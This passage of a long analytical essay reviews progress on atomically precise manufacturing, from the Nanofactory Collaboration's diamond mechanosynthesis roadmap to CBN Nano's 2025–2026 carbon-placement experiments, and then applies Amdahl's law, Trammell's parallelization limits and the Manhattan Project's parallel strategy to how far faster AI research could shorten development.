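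A developer who starts with ribosomes doesn't have to invent a programmable molecular machine or find a way to make trillions of them, because bacteria already make them. Experiments with biological molecules can also be quick. According to the roadmap, a well-equipped laboratory in 2007 could design and make a new DNA structure of a familiar type in about a day.

A ribosome can't put a molecule in a chosen place. Its one basic operation is to add an amino acid to the end of a chain. The messenger RNA determines which amino acid comes next, and folding determines where it ends up. A ribosome can make the parts of a positioning arm, but it can't act as the arm. Researchers still have to design proteins that fit together, move when they should and hold a reactive molecule steady, which is harder than designing a single protein that folds.

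Engineers could get somewhat further by imitating it. The roadmap's next step is an artificial machine that links other kinds of units into polymers tougher than protein. But the roadmap says that making ceramics and other hard solids will probably require machines that move a tip from place to place, because "biomimetic approaches appear to have limited value in this area".

The ribosome replaces the first generation of molecular tools and helps somewhat with the second. It does little for the step from polymers to stiff solids, which was already the weakest part of the protein route. The ribosome therefore doesn't prove that a nanofactory could come quickly, because it represents only the part of the work that evolution has finished.

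### Building diamond directly

Freitas and Merkle argued that developing protein or polymer machines first would be a detour, and that researchers should learn to build diamond with a scanning probe microscope from the start. The Nanofactory Collaboration grew out of work they began in 2000. By 2010 it had 25 participants in four countries, who paid for the work themselves or through their institutions.

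The plan begins with mechanosynthesis on diamond. A tip adds a few atoms to a surface or removes them, picks up a new load and repeats this until it has built a small part, such as a gear or a bearing. In the next stage, programmable assembly, a gripper fits finished parts together, for example by pushing a peg into a hole, to make motors and manipulator arms. Parallel operation then requires millions of these small production lines working side by side, and the last stage combines them into a nanofactory. The Collaboration also lists design software, which every stage needs, as a separate capability.

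Each stage produces equipment that the next one needs. Assembly needs parts that only mechanosynthesis can make, and the parallel production lines need arms and grippers small enough to pack together by the million. In 2007 Freitas and Merkle finished a three-year computer study of nine mechanosynthesis tips and 65 reaction sequences. They calculated that these would be enough to build diamond, graphene and more of the same tips, so a laboratory with one complete set could make all its later ones. The first tips, however, have to be made with existing methods, and the Collaboration's list of *Remaining Technical Challenges* still includes a request for proposals on how to do this.

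Ordinary microscopes were far from what the plan needed. The Collaboration most urgently wanted one that could move its tip a thousandth of a millimetre away and return it to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres of the same spot. Contamination was another problem, because in a typical laboratory vacuum a stray molecule will hit and spoil an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds on average. The Collaboration suggested working inside a sealed box about 20 micrometres wide, which would usually contain no stray molecules.

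Parallel operation looks like the least certain stage. According to the roadmap's calculations, a mechanism about 100 nanometres across could move its tip thousands or millions of times a second and process its own weight of material in a day or less. A full-sized microscope can't approach either rate, yet it would have to build the first such mechanism. A solid cube of that width contains about 100 million atoms, or 50 million carbon pairs. Placing them without breaks or mistakes would take 95 years at one pair a minute, or about 19 months at one pair a second.

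A developer could shorten this by using many tips, finding a faster microscope or designing a smaller first mechanism, but a lot of work would remain after the first mechanism worked. Phoenix had suggested that a full nanofactory might follow a self-replicating fabricator within months or even weeks. In an interview with the Lifeboat Foundation from about 2007, Freitas said he was very sceptical of this. A factory has problems that a lone fabricator doesn't, such as coordinating trillions of units, getting raw material to all of them, removing bad parts and rerouting work when a production line fails. He expected engineers to have to build, test and redesign systems for all of this. In his experience, many diamond-building reactions that looked reasonable at first didn't work well when studied more closely.

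Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had spent years moving molecules with these microscopes, raised the strongest objection. In a 2004 debate, he argued that even the most basic reaction in the plan was "practically near-impossible". Some steps needed two tips to meet at an exact point, and he didn't see how an experimenter could find one tip with the other. Tips also changed without warning. He had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip when he was trying to push it across a surface.

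Freitas and Merkle generally told critics that these were problems for research to solve. When the physicist Richard Jones published his own objections in 2008, they called them "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). They gave Moriarty a better answer by asking him to try mechanosynthesis himself. He joined the project and began his experiments in October 2008.

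### The Collaboration's schedule

In its published timeline, which assumed ideal funding, the Collaboration planned to complete the first three stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030, according to the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. Freitas gave the Lifeboat Foundation a rough budget of $1–5 million a year for the first five years, $20–50 million a year for the next six, and then about $100 million a year. He estimated that a simple desktop nanofactory would be working in year 16, after about $900 million in spending. He warned that a badly focused project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

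At the end of 2026, only part of the first stage works. The Ottawa team has transferred carbon onto silicon by mechanical force alone, but the Collaboration's first big milestone was to do this on diamond. Nobody has used a gripper to put such parts together or run millions of production lines.

Lack of money explains a lot of this. The Collaboration valued the time and equipment its members contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. That comes to $3.8 million over ten years, less than half a percent of the $900 million budget that Freitas's schedule assumed, so the schedule isn't much of a guide to what the Collaboration should have achieved.

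The first milestone is a fairer test because it got a good part of its funding. Freitas had estimated that $5 million over five years would be enough to do simple mechanosynthesis on diamond, if there were no major technical hitches. Moriarty's experiments received about $3 million for five years. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images. The group then switched to silicon and had much more success. Good diamond surfaces were hard to prepare, and damaged tips were harder to repair than on silicon, where the experimenter can apply a voltage pulse or push the tip gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

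This delay arose because the calculations had assumed a good tip and a clean surface, and getting those turned out to be most of the work. It didn't come from a missing generation of tools or from bad chemistry in the calculations. With more money, several groups could have tried different materials at once, and one of them might have found a way around the problem years earlier.

The Collaboration faded after that. In December 2013, its website still described building a nanofactory as its long-term goal in the present tense, but the current version uses the past tense. Freitas and Merkle's full research proposal, which their *Nanofactory Roadmap* page dates to 2008, came out only in 2025. In 2023 titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead at the moment", but added that a new technique could revive it. The Ottawa experiments revived mechanosynthesis three years later.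 The team used a fresh tool molecule for each transfer, which avoided some of Moriarty's trouble with tips. That supports Freitas and Merkle's view that the problems were solvable, although progress took much longer than they had planned.

Freitas's later estimate was longer than his earlier one of 16 years. A newspaper article, which the Foresight Institute summarised, quoted him as expecting nanofactories in 20 years for about a billion dollars. Both estimates count from the start of serious funding, so neither gives a calendar date.

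### The 2007 roadmap

The 2007 roadmap predicts that work on proteins and work on scanning probe microscopes will help each other and then merge. For example, scanning probes could make small patterns on a crystal that serve as sockets for self-assembled molecules. The roadmap gives a range of years for each of several levels of capability, and the table below converts these ranges to dates.

| Level | Expected dates | New production methods | Typical product |
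|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 2009–2017 | Arrays of probe tips; self-assembly of DNA, protein and other parts | Layered crystals; soft structures of about 10 million atoms |
| Level 1 | 2012–2022 | Artificial molecular machines that build polymers | Tough polymer systems of about 100 million atoms |
| Level 2 | 2017–2032 | Molecular machines that build solids from small molecules | Systems of about a billion atoms in many engineering materials |
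| Level 3 | 2022–2037 | Arrays of those machines that can be scaled up | Systems as complicated as the large products of 2007 |
| Level 3+ | 2022–2037 or later | Large arrays | Objects of about a kilogram |

The last row is effectively a nanofactory. Each main level arrives three to five years after the one before on the early dates, and five to ten years after on the late dates. The contributors had little to base these numbers on. They called the later stages speculative and wrote that nobody could draw firm conclusions about development times or costs without concrete designs.

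The first two predicted date ranges have now passed. Researchers made DNA structures of the predicted size by 2017, but tip arrays are not building layered crystals in several materials, and no artificial molecular machine produces tough polymers by the gram. Participants at Foresight's 2023 workshop were still comparing designs for a first machine that could position molecular blocks. The range for Level 2 ends in 2032. To meet that date, developers would have to reach Level 1 and then develop the solid-building machines in about five years, but even the roadmap's early dates allow five years for the second step alone.

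The roadmap was partly a call for funding, so its missed dates have the same weakness as evidence as the Collaboration's. About a decade later, James Lewis, writing for the Foresight Institute, compared it with the roadmap chipmakers used to coordinate their work. Chipmakers could pay for each new generation of machines by selling chips from the previous one. Atomically precise manufacturing has no previous generation of products to sell, so the money for its first generation has to come from industries that want something else.

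Drug companies pay for better protein design whether or not it leads to a nanofactory, and every improvement gives the protein route better tools. The diamond route has no comparable customer. Freitas and Merkle hoped that one successful demonstration would attract companies and governments, and the roadmap's contributors looked for early products that would be valuable in tiny amounts, such as sensors and parts for quantum computers. Until one of those products sells, a developer on the diamond route has to pay for several generations of tools before making anything a customer wants.

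## What laboratories have built with atomic precision

Moriarty's group at Nottingham began the first laboratory test of the diamond route in October 2008. Until then, the evidence for building on diamond had come from computer models. Moriarty had pointed out that nobody had managed even the simplest step, pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him asking how anyone could claim there were no showstoppers when "not one experiment has been done". After ten months of work on diamond, his group had a few poorly resolved images and moved to silicon.

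### Why diamond was hard to work with

A scanning tunnelling microscope makes images by measuring a tiny current between its tip and the surface. Moriarty's group wanted to drive reactions by force, so it also needed an atomic force microscope, which measures how hard the surface pushes or pulls on the tip. Experimenters need to see individual atoms to aim at one and to check afterwards whether a reaction has happened. When the project began, nobody had published an atomic force microscope image showing the individual atoms of a diamond surface. Another group published the first one in 2010.

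Silicon surfaces are much easier to prepare than diamond ones. An experimenter passes a current through the silicon sample until it reaches about 1,200°C and then lets it cool, which routinely leaves large atomically flat areas. Diamond is also too hard to use for repairing a damaged tip.

The atoms on a silicon surface pair up, and each pair tilts like a seesaw. The Nottingham group used its tip to flip pairs from one tilt to the other by force alone. This showed mechanical control over bonds, although it didn't add or remove any atoms.

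The group also imaged the end of its tip. According to Foresight Institute's *2013 conference video mechanical atom manipulation*, the researchers attached a C60 molecule, a ball of 60 carbon atoms, to the tip and scanned it over a single reactive atom on the surface. Because the surface atom was sharper than the molecule, the image showed the molecule, including the five carbon atoms at its lowest point.

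In January 2015 Moriarty, Jarvis and two colleagues applied for a grant to build a three-dimensional nanoparticle one atom at a time. They described even this goal as exceptionally challenging in their published proposal, *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*.

### Research that continued in private

*Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post on computational chemist Damian Allis's website, Somewhereville, says that papers on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped appearing in 2011. In 2023 the published record made the field look nearly dead, but some of its researchers had moved to a private company. Allis's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* says that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two prominent supporters of diamond nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the business in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies.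 Freitas and Merkle have co-written recent papers from the company, and the Canadian government has helped pay for the work.

CBN's results show that the 2023 judgement was already mistaken when it was made. The company placed its first carbon atoms about 18 years after Allis joined its predecessor, but that isn't a good estimate of how long the work had to take, because the size of the effort for most of those years isn't public. The May 2026 paper has 47 authors, far more people than Moriarty had.

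### Swapping the tip and the surface

Experimenters often repair the tip of an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope by pushing it into the surface, and afterwards they don't know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. CBN's method deals with this problem by making the moving part flat. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the sharp tip with a small silicon chip and putting the sharp objects on the surface opposite.

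The team etched a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall into each chip, then heated the chip to 1,200°C for five minutes, which turned the peak into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. The same treatment makes ordinary silicon samples easy to prepare, and a chip can go through it at least a dozen times. The new chips spared the team from reshaping silicon tips inside the microscope, which had taken anywhere from a few hours to a month per tip and given little control over the result.

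The sharp objects are the tool molecules. Each has a rigid cage with the same structure as a tiny piece of diamond, except that a germanium atom replaces one carbon. Three legs bond to the silicon below, and a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap points upwards. The team evaporates the molecules onto the silicon, where they land at random. Many don't stand upright, but those that do are the tallest, so they give the clearest images.

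As the chip passes over an upright molecule, the molecule acts as a fixed tip and images the chip's terrace. Moving to another molecule is like changing the tip, but the experimenter can go straight back to the same atoms on the chip. The experimenter can therefore use one molecule for the chemistry and the next to check the result.

Barrera and colleagues first used this arrangement to remove hydrogen. A hydrogen atom on the chip would be about 2 electronvolts more stable on the tool, but when the tool is farther away, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the atom has far too little thermal energy to cross it. Moving the tool closer lowers the barrier until it disappears, and the hydrogen moves across. Chemists would normally use heat to overcome such a barrier, but heat would act on every molecule in the flask.

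The reaction removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts, but it was the intended atom only 20 times. In the one failed attempt, the tool apparently broke, the next approach went too deep, and a large area of the chip lost its hydrogen. The team had to coat it again before continuing. In a second set of 24 attempts, the tools removed one atom every time and hit the target 21 times.

### Placing a pair of carbon atoms

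Cowie and colleagues used the same kind of microscope for the carbon transfers they reported in May 2026. The silicon atoms on a hydrogen-coated chip form rows with troughs between them. The team used short voltage pulses to expose two silicon atoms on opposite sides of a trough. They removed the tool's iodine cap away from this site so that the iodine wouldn't land where they wanted to build. The image immediately became less sharp, which confirmed that the cap had gone.

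They then centred the exposed carbon pair under the two reactive atoms and turned off the feedback system that normally controls the gap. Each approach went 50 picometres closer than the last, and after each one they pulled back and took another image. When the image changed, they moved to an unused tool molecule and took a close-up of the site.

Just before the transfer, the carbon pair is bonded to both the tool's germanium atom and one of the silicon atoms. The calculated strengths of the two bonds differ by about 1%, so the team needed the experiment to find out which would break as the tool pulled away. The germanium bond usually broke, leaving the other end of the carbon pair free to bond to the second silicon atom.

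The microscope shows the shape of a feature but doesn't directly identify its elements. Cowie and colleagues compared their images with simulated ones and ruled out known surface defects. They also had a sample of the same structure that MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) had made in a different way, by using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on silicon (*Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*). Together, these are good evidence that the feature is a carbon pair, although both groups work at CBN and no outside laboratory has repeated the experiment.

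The largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs (18 atoms) lying along the surface. The team also added carbon on top of a pair already in place to make a four-atom chain. In another sequence, they placed two pairs side by side, then extended each into a chain. The table gives the success rate of each step and the chance of completing the sequence up to that point, assuming errors are independent and nobody repairs them.

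| Step | Successes | Success rate | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

The last step may have been less reliable because the finished chain was so close. The team repeatedly got the same wrong product at that step, possibly because the tool bonded to the neighbouring chain. If so, crowding causes errors, and a dense solid could have lower yields than these small patterns. But with only 32 attempts, the true success rate for this step could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%.

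### Removing silicon

Blue and colleagues reported a 54% yield for the same tool on bare silicon in June 2026, which shows how much the hydrogen coating helps. The loose end of the carbon pair has one obvious place to go on a coated chip with two exposed atoms, but it can settle in several positions on bare silicon. The unpredictable results limited the team to sequences of about five operations.

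The redesigned tool has carbon in place of germanium. It holds the carbon pair more tightly, with a bond of about 5.5 electronvolts instead of 5.2, and it never left the pair on the chip. It removed silicon 163 times, including 100 times at 77 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can provide. The team used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms in a row.

This was useful for repairs too. Sometimes an operation dislodged two silicon atoms and left one loose on the surface. The team could see the loose atom in the next image and remove it with another tool.

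### How far these yields would go

A small machine part would need thousands of operations, and even small error rates compound quickly. If each step works with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that *n* steps all work is *pⁿ*. At 93% per step, a nine-step pattern like the X should come out right in about 52% of attempts, but a run of 100 steps would succeed only about once in 1,400 attempts. A 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in a million per step.

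Even the redesigned silicon tool's perfect record over 163 attempts doesn't come close to demonstrating that. A tool that fails 2% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of matching it. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than once in a million operations would take about three million successes in a row.

That test would take a long time at the current speed. Neither of the 2026 papers gives a time per operation, but the 2025 hydrogen experiment shows roughly how much work is involved. In the example that Barrera and colleagues describe, the hydrogen atom came off on the fourth approach. The team took two images before the first approach, one after each approach and one at the end with a different molecule, so removing a single atom took seven images. If each image took a minute, three million operations would take 40 years on one microscope. A hundred microscopes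 could do it in about five months, but changing the tool's design would mean starting the count again.

At seven minutes per carbon pair, a single microscope would need about 665 years to build the solid 100-nanometre cube used as an estimate for a first fast mechanism.

Error correction would make the required yield much easier to reach. If the microscope detected every failure and the operator could undo it and try again, 10,000 steps with a 93% success rate would take only about 10,750 attempts. Without correction, completing that many steps without an error would be practically impossible. However, almost every error would have to be both visible and repairable. Reducing a 7% failure rate to a final error rate of one in a million would require correcting all but about one in 70,000 failures.

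Some of CBN's failures would probably be easier to repair than others. Of the 351 operations in the table, 24 went wrong. In nine of those, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the chip instead of leaving carbon. Cowie and colleagues cite earlier work in which a microscope tip put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon, so this damage may be repairable. But 11 failures produced one-off features that the team couldn't explain, and repairs are hard to plan when the structure is unknown. In a solid object, the operator would also have to find each mistake before the next layer covered it.

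A factory could instead throw away bad parts. This works for short sequences, since the four-step one would need only about 1.4 attempts per good copy. For a part that takes 100 steps, the factory would discard about 1,400 copies for each one it kept. It would probably need better yields, repair and smaller parts together.

Checking less often would save time, but repair depends on the frequent images. A faster system would need a quicker way to detect errors, perhaps from the force or current during the reaction.

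### What DNA and protein machines can position

DNA laboratories, by contrast, can make enormous numbers of copies but can't place each part very finely. In DNA origami, researchers design short strands that fold a long one into a chosen shape. They mix the strands in water, and the shapes assemble themselves. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, report that one small batch can contain about a trillion copies. A typical flat structure has about 200 points where a chemist can attach a molecule such as a dye or an enzyme. One batch could therefore put about 200 trillion molecules at planned positions, while the largest pattern made in Ottawa has nine carbon pairs.

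Those 200 points cover 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, which puts them about 7 nanometres apart. On the silicon surface that CBN uses, each point's share of that area would contain about 300 atoms. Shvydun and colleagues describe the attachments as atomically precise, which fairly describes which atoms are bonded to which. It doesn't mean that a DNA structure can hold a reactive molecule still to within a fraction of an atom's width. DNA is flexible, and everything attached to it moves in warm water.

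Researchers have also made DNA structures that move, including boxes, gears and rotors. They can change a structure's shape by adding another strand of DNA or by changing the acidity, temperature or light. This is enough to open a container and release a drug. A machine that builds things by positioning their parts would also have to stop at many different places and stay at each one while a reaction happened, which a switch with two or three shapes can't do.

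Recent work has mostly improved the size and yield of these structures. In June, Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a digest of molecular nanotechnology, reported on rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding origami faster and with fewer failures. It also listed software for designing DNA structures around a micrometre across. Larger structures could carry more tools, but making a structure larger doesn't bring its attachment points closer together.

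The digest's main commercial news about proteins was a new company, Skape Bio, which plans to sell small designed proteins that bind to a family of receptors on the surface of cells. Many drugs act on these receptors, so this is another case of medical demand funding tools that the protein route needs. A protein that fits a receptor binds it in one arrangement, often very precisely, as natural enzymes do with the molecules they react. The protein's shape fixes this arrangement, so a researcher who wants the reaction to happen somewhere else usually has to design another protein. Drexler's positioning arm would have to hold its load just as firmly and also move it to a new place on command.

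Jeremy Barton, who co-wrote the CBN papers, is now trying to provide that kind of control. According to XPRIZE's *Dr. Jeremy Barton*, he spent 15 years working on atomically precise fabrication with scanning probes and now runs the Nano Dynamics Institute. He wants to move molecular machines electronically along several axes at once, whereas most current designs respond to a single input. His plans draw on protein engineering. Sensors and reconfigurable circuits would come first, and the longer-term aim is a "3D Printer for Atoms".

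### Where the work stands on each route

CBN's experiments belong to the first stage of Freitas and Merkle's route. The largest continuous piece of carbon the company has built is four atoms long. A gear or bearing would need a solid, three-dimensional structure of the kind Moriarty proposed to attempt in 2015.

The tools are another limitation, because each molecule can deliver only one carbon pair and the operator has to find a new molecule for every addition. That is manageable for 18 atoms, but the 100-nanometre cube would use up 50 million molecules. Freitas and Merkle's plan depends on tools that can be reloaded.

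The next experiments may first expand the set of reactions. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics organisation, says CBN's conference abstracts describe work on carbon pairs with one or two hydrogen atoms attached. Unlike a plain carbon pair, a pair with a hydrogen atom at one end has two different ends, so the team would have to control which way round it lands.

DNA origami and designed proteins are the early parts of Drexler's route. Researchers can make them in large numbers and attach useful molecules to them, but no one has built a DNA or protein arm that can carry out a programmed series of bond-forming reactions at chosen places on a solid.

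## How dependent steps set a minimum development time

A team that wanted such an arm would have to complete other steps before building it, and some of those steps couldn't start until others were finished. The benefit of faster thinking would depend on what delays each step.

### Waiting for a tool, a result or a stock

Sometimes a step needs a tool that doesn't exist yet. Rawstern's interview *All About Bootstrapping* (2003) quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's view that building a nanofactory has to start with a working fabricator. A design for one isn't enough. Designers can sometimes find a way to do without a missing tool, as Watt did when he used a linkage in place of flat guides, and better designers will build fewer bad versions before a good one. But somebody still has to build the tool or its replacement.

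Some steps depend on the result of an earlier one. For example, Cowie and colleagues had to find out by experiment which of two nearly equal bonds would break before they could rely on their carbon transfer in longer sequences. A developer who can predict such a result well enough doesn't have to wait for it. A developer can also guess and go ahead, at the risk of wasting the work.

A step may also need a large enough stock of machines or material. Phoenix's tabletop nanofactory design needs about 10¹⁷ fabricators. A developer with one perfect fabricator and a complete set of drawings might have nothing left to invent or learn, but would still have to wait for the rest to be made. Developers can shorten the wait by thinking of a faster way to make fabricators or a design that needs fewer, and fabricators that copy themselves would shorten it enormously.

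These waits can vary a lot even within one industry. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that factories can start printing a new AI chip design within weeks, but would need about 12 months to print as many chips as the world already has. They base the 12 months on NVIDIA's sales of AI chips, which had been doubling about once a year. If the new chips need a new factory, building it takes years.

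One delay can also have several causes. A developer who spends 40 years testing a mechanosynthesis tool's reliability on one microscope is waiting for a result, but the wait is that long because there are too few microscopes.

### Adding up the steps

If the design, building, testing and analysis in one iteration take times *d*, *b*, *t* and *a*, the minimum development time *T* is

*T* = Σ (*d* + *b* + *t* + *a*)

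where the sum covers every iteration in every tool generation along the longest dependent chain.

The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum development time, because other work can go on at the same time. Suppose a molecular arm takes nine months to develop, its supply of raw material takes six, and joining the two takes another three. The total is 12 months, because the supply will be ready before the arm is. Developing the supply in one month would save no time. Developing the arm in four months would save only three months, because the team would then have to wait for the supply.

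*T* is the minimum time for one particular plan, so a team that finds a better plan may take less. A team will take longer than *T* if it runs out of money.

Design and analysis are thinking, while building and testing are physical work. Let *s* be the share of *T* that goes to physical work, which leaves 1 − *s* for thinking. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the total falls to *T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). The project therefore speeds up by a factor of

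1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, the thinking term shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/*s*. If physical work takes a quarter of the time, the project can never go more than four times faster. The gain may be smaller than the formula suggests, because a different chain with more physical work can become the longest one.

This is Amdahl's law, with physical work in place of the computing steps that have to run in sequence. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued that engineers expected too much from machines with many processors. About 40% of computers' instructions were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Extra processors could therefore make the whole job at most five to seven times faster.

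Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the law as a formula and then objected to how people used it. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had three physics programs in which the serial part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. With 1,024 processors, the formula gives a speedup of about 110 to 200. They reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they used the extra processors to run larger problems, in which the parallel part grew while the serial part stayed about the same size.

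A developer who thinks faster could apply Gustafson's point by studying hundreds of designs in the time it once took to study one. That would be useful, but building the first working nanofactory is closer to Amdahl's case, in which the job has a fixed size and what matters is when it is finished. Studying more designs would bring that date forward only if it led to better experiments, so that the team needed fewer rounds of them.

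Economists and AI researchers have since applied similar reasoning to AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the novel part of a task like the serial part of a computation in Amdahl's law. The results of Benjamin Jones's model, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, depend on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law assumes the strongest possible bottleneck, in which no amount of extra thought can make up for a missing test, and this is too pessimistic for some tests.

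### An example with ten generations

As an illustration, suppose a nanofactory is ten tool generations away, and each generation takes two years of thought and one year of physical work. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Assumption | Thought | Physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Thought is 1,000 times faster | 7 days | 10 years | About 10 years |
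| Physical work is also 10 times faster | 7 days | 1 year | About 1 year |
| Half as many generations are also enough | 4 days | 6 months | About 6 months |

Faster thought saves 20 years, more than any other change in the table, but further speedups would save little. At 100 times human speed, the project would already take only 10.2 years. Going from a thousand times human speed to a million would save one more week.

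Once thought is this fast, the total development time is roughly the number of generations multiplied by the physical time each one takes, so halving either number halves the total. Speeding up physical work has a bigger effect in the table only because the example makes it ten times faster but just halves the number of generations.

The tenfold speedup is also a strong assumption, because it has to apply to all the physical work on the chain. Faster microscopes, for example, would not shorten a wear test that takes months. If half of the work were ten times faster and the other half stayed the same, each generation would still take 0.55 years and all ten would take 5.5 years.

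The original split between thought and physical work matters just as much. With one year of thought and two of physical work per generation, the project would still take 30 years at human speed, but fast thought would reduce it to 20 years instead of 10. Two people who agree on how long humans would need and how fast an AI thinks could therefore differ by a decade in their estimates for the AI if they assume different splits.

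Better thinking can reduce the number of tests a design needs, which faster thinking alone can't do. Suppose the year of physical work in each generation consists of twelve month-long tests, each depending on the one before. A designer who needed only three tests per generation would finish ten generations in about two and a half years, without faster equipment.

Much of the disagreement about AI and science concerns savings of this kind. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what smarter AI can achieve in science. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he can't confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around those bottlenecks. The time formula is compatible with both views, and which one is right depends on whether a clever enough designer could remove most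 of the builds and tests in the sum.

### When extra researchers stop helping

The example uses a single number for faster thought, but an AI developer could get it either by making each AI think faster or by running more AIs. Running more only helps if they can divide the work.

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues that standard models of technological progress leave out this limit (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). The models do allow for some inefficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, includes a "stepping on toes effect", in which researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way and each new one adds less. But each new researcher still adds something. If quadrupling the researchers doubles the speed of progress, a million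 times as many will make it about 1,000 times faster, and enough researchers could finish any project in an arbitrarily short time.

Trammell describes a hypothetical robot factory whose engineers want to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at once, but they would have to develop the simulator first.

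He calls such things parallelization technology, meaning anything that lets people or AIs divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another example. In his model, the amount of useful research equals the research effort available or the amount that parallelization technology can handle, whichever is smaller. Once effort exceeds what the technology can handle, adding more doesn't increase useful research until the technology improves.

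What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the limit makes no difference and the usual forecasts hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion in technology still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

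Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with slow growth in the number of researchers, but it might not keep up with a population of AI researchers that grew very quickly. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. That could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Experiments also have what he calls serial depth. For example, a developer with more chips can train more AI models at once, but needs faster chips to finish any one training run sooner.

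AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by getting better at choosing what to study. Trammell thinks AIs might eventually think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. They are much less varied now, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

The robot factory example is a convincing argument that a limit exists at any given moment, but it doesn't show how high that limit is. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question, and he doesn't conclude that the limit will necessarily delay anything. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which new agents mostly repeat each other's work.

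Equipment partly limits how fast mechanosynthesis can be developed. A thousand AI designers sharing one microscope would spend most of their time waiting for it. More microscopes would let them test more tool molecules at once, but they still couldn't test a gripper on finished parts until someone had made those parts.

### Parallel bets in the Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War shows what a developer with almost unlimited money can do about dependent steps. A uranium bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up 0.72% of natural uranium and is only slightly lighter than the rest. By 1941, scientists had identified seven ways to separate it, but none had worked at close to the necessary scale (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

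In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned against choosing a method too early. Five methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily make one of them six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who took charge that autumn, made it a rule to build both when the choice was between a good method and a promising one.

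He built two enormous separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Y-12 plant used magnets to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, since the paths of lighter atoms bend more. K-25 pumped uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through more easily. To save more time, the project skipped the pilot stage between laboratory research and full-scale production.

Groves also went ahead with the plants while guessing at results he didn't have. In October 1942 he asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, and they told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

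By the spring of 1944 neither Y-12 nor K-25 was producing uranium rich enough in uranium-235. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, engineers had kept changing the design of Y-12 during construction, and K-25 still lacked a suitable barrier. In June Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested adding a third method that the project had rejected earlier. It used heat to raise the proportion of uranium-235 slightly, and the other plants could then enrich the uranium further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the S-50 plant, which consisted of 21 copies of the US Navy's experimental equipment.

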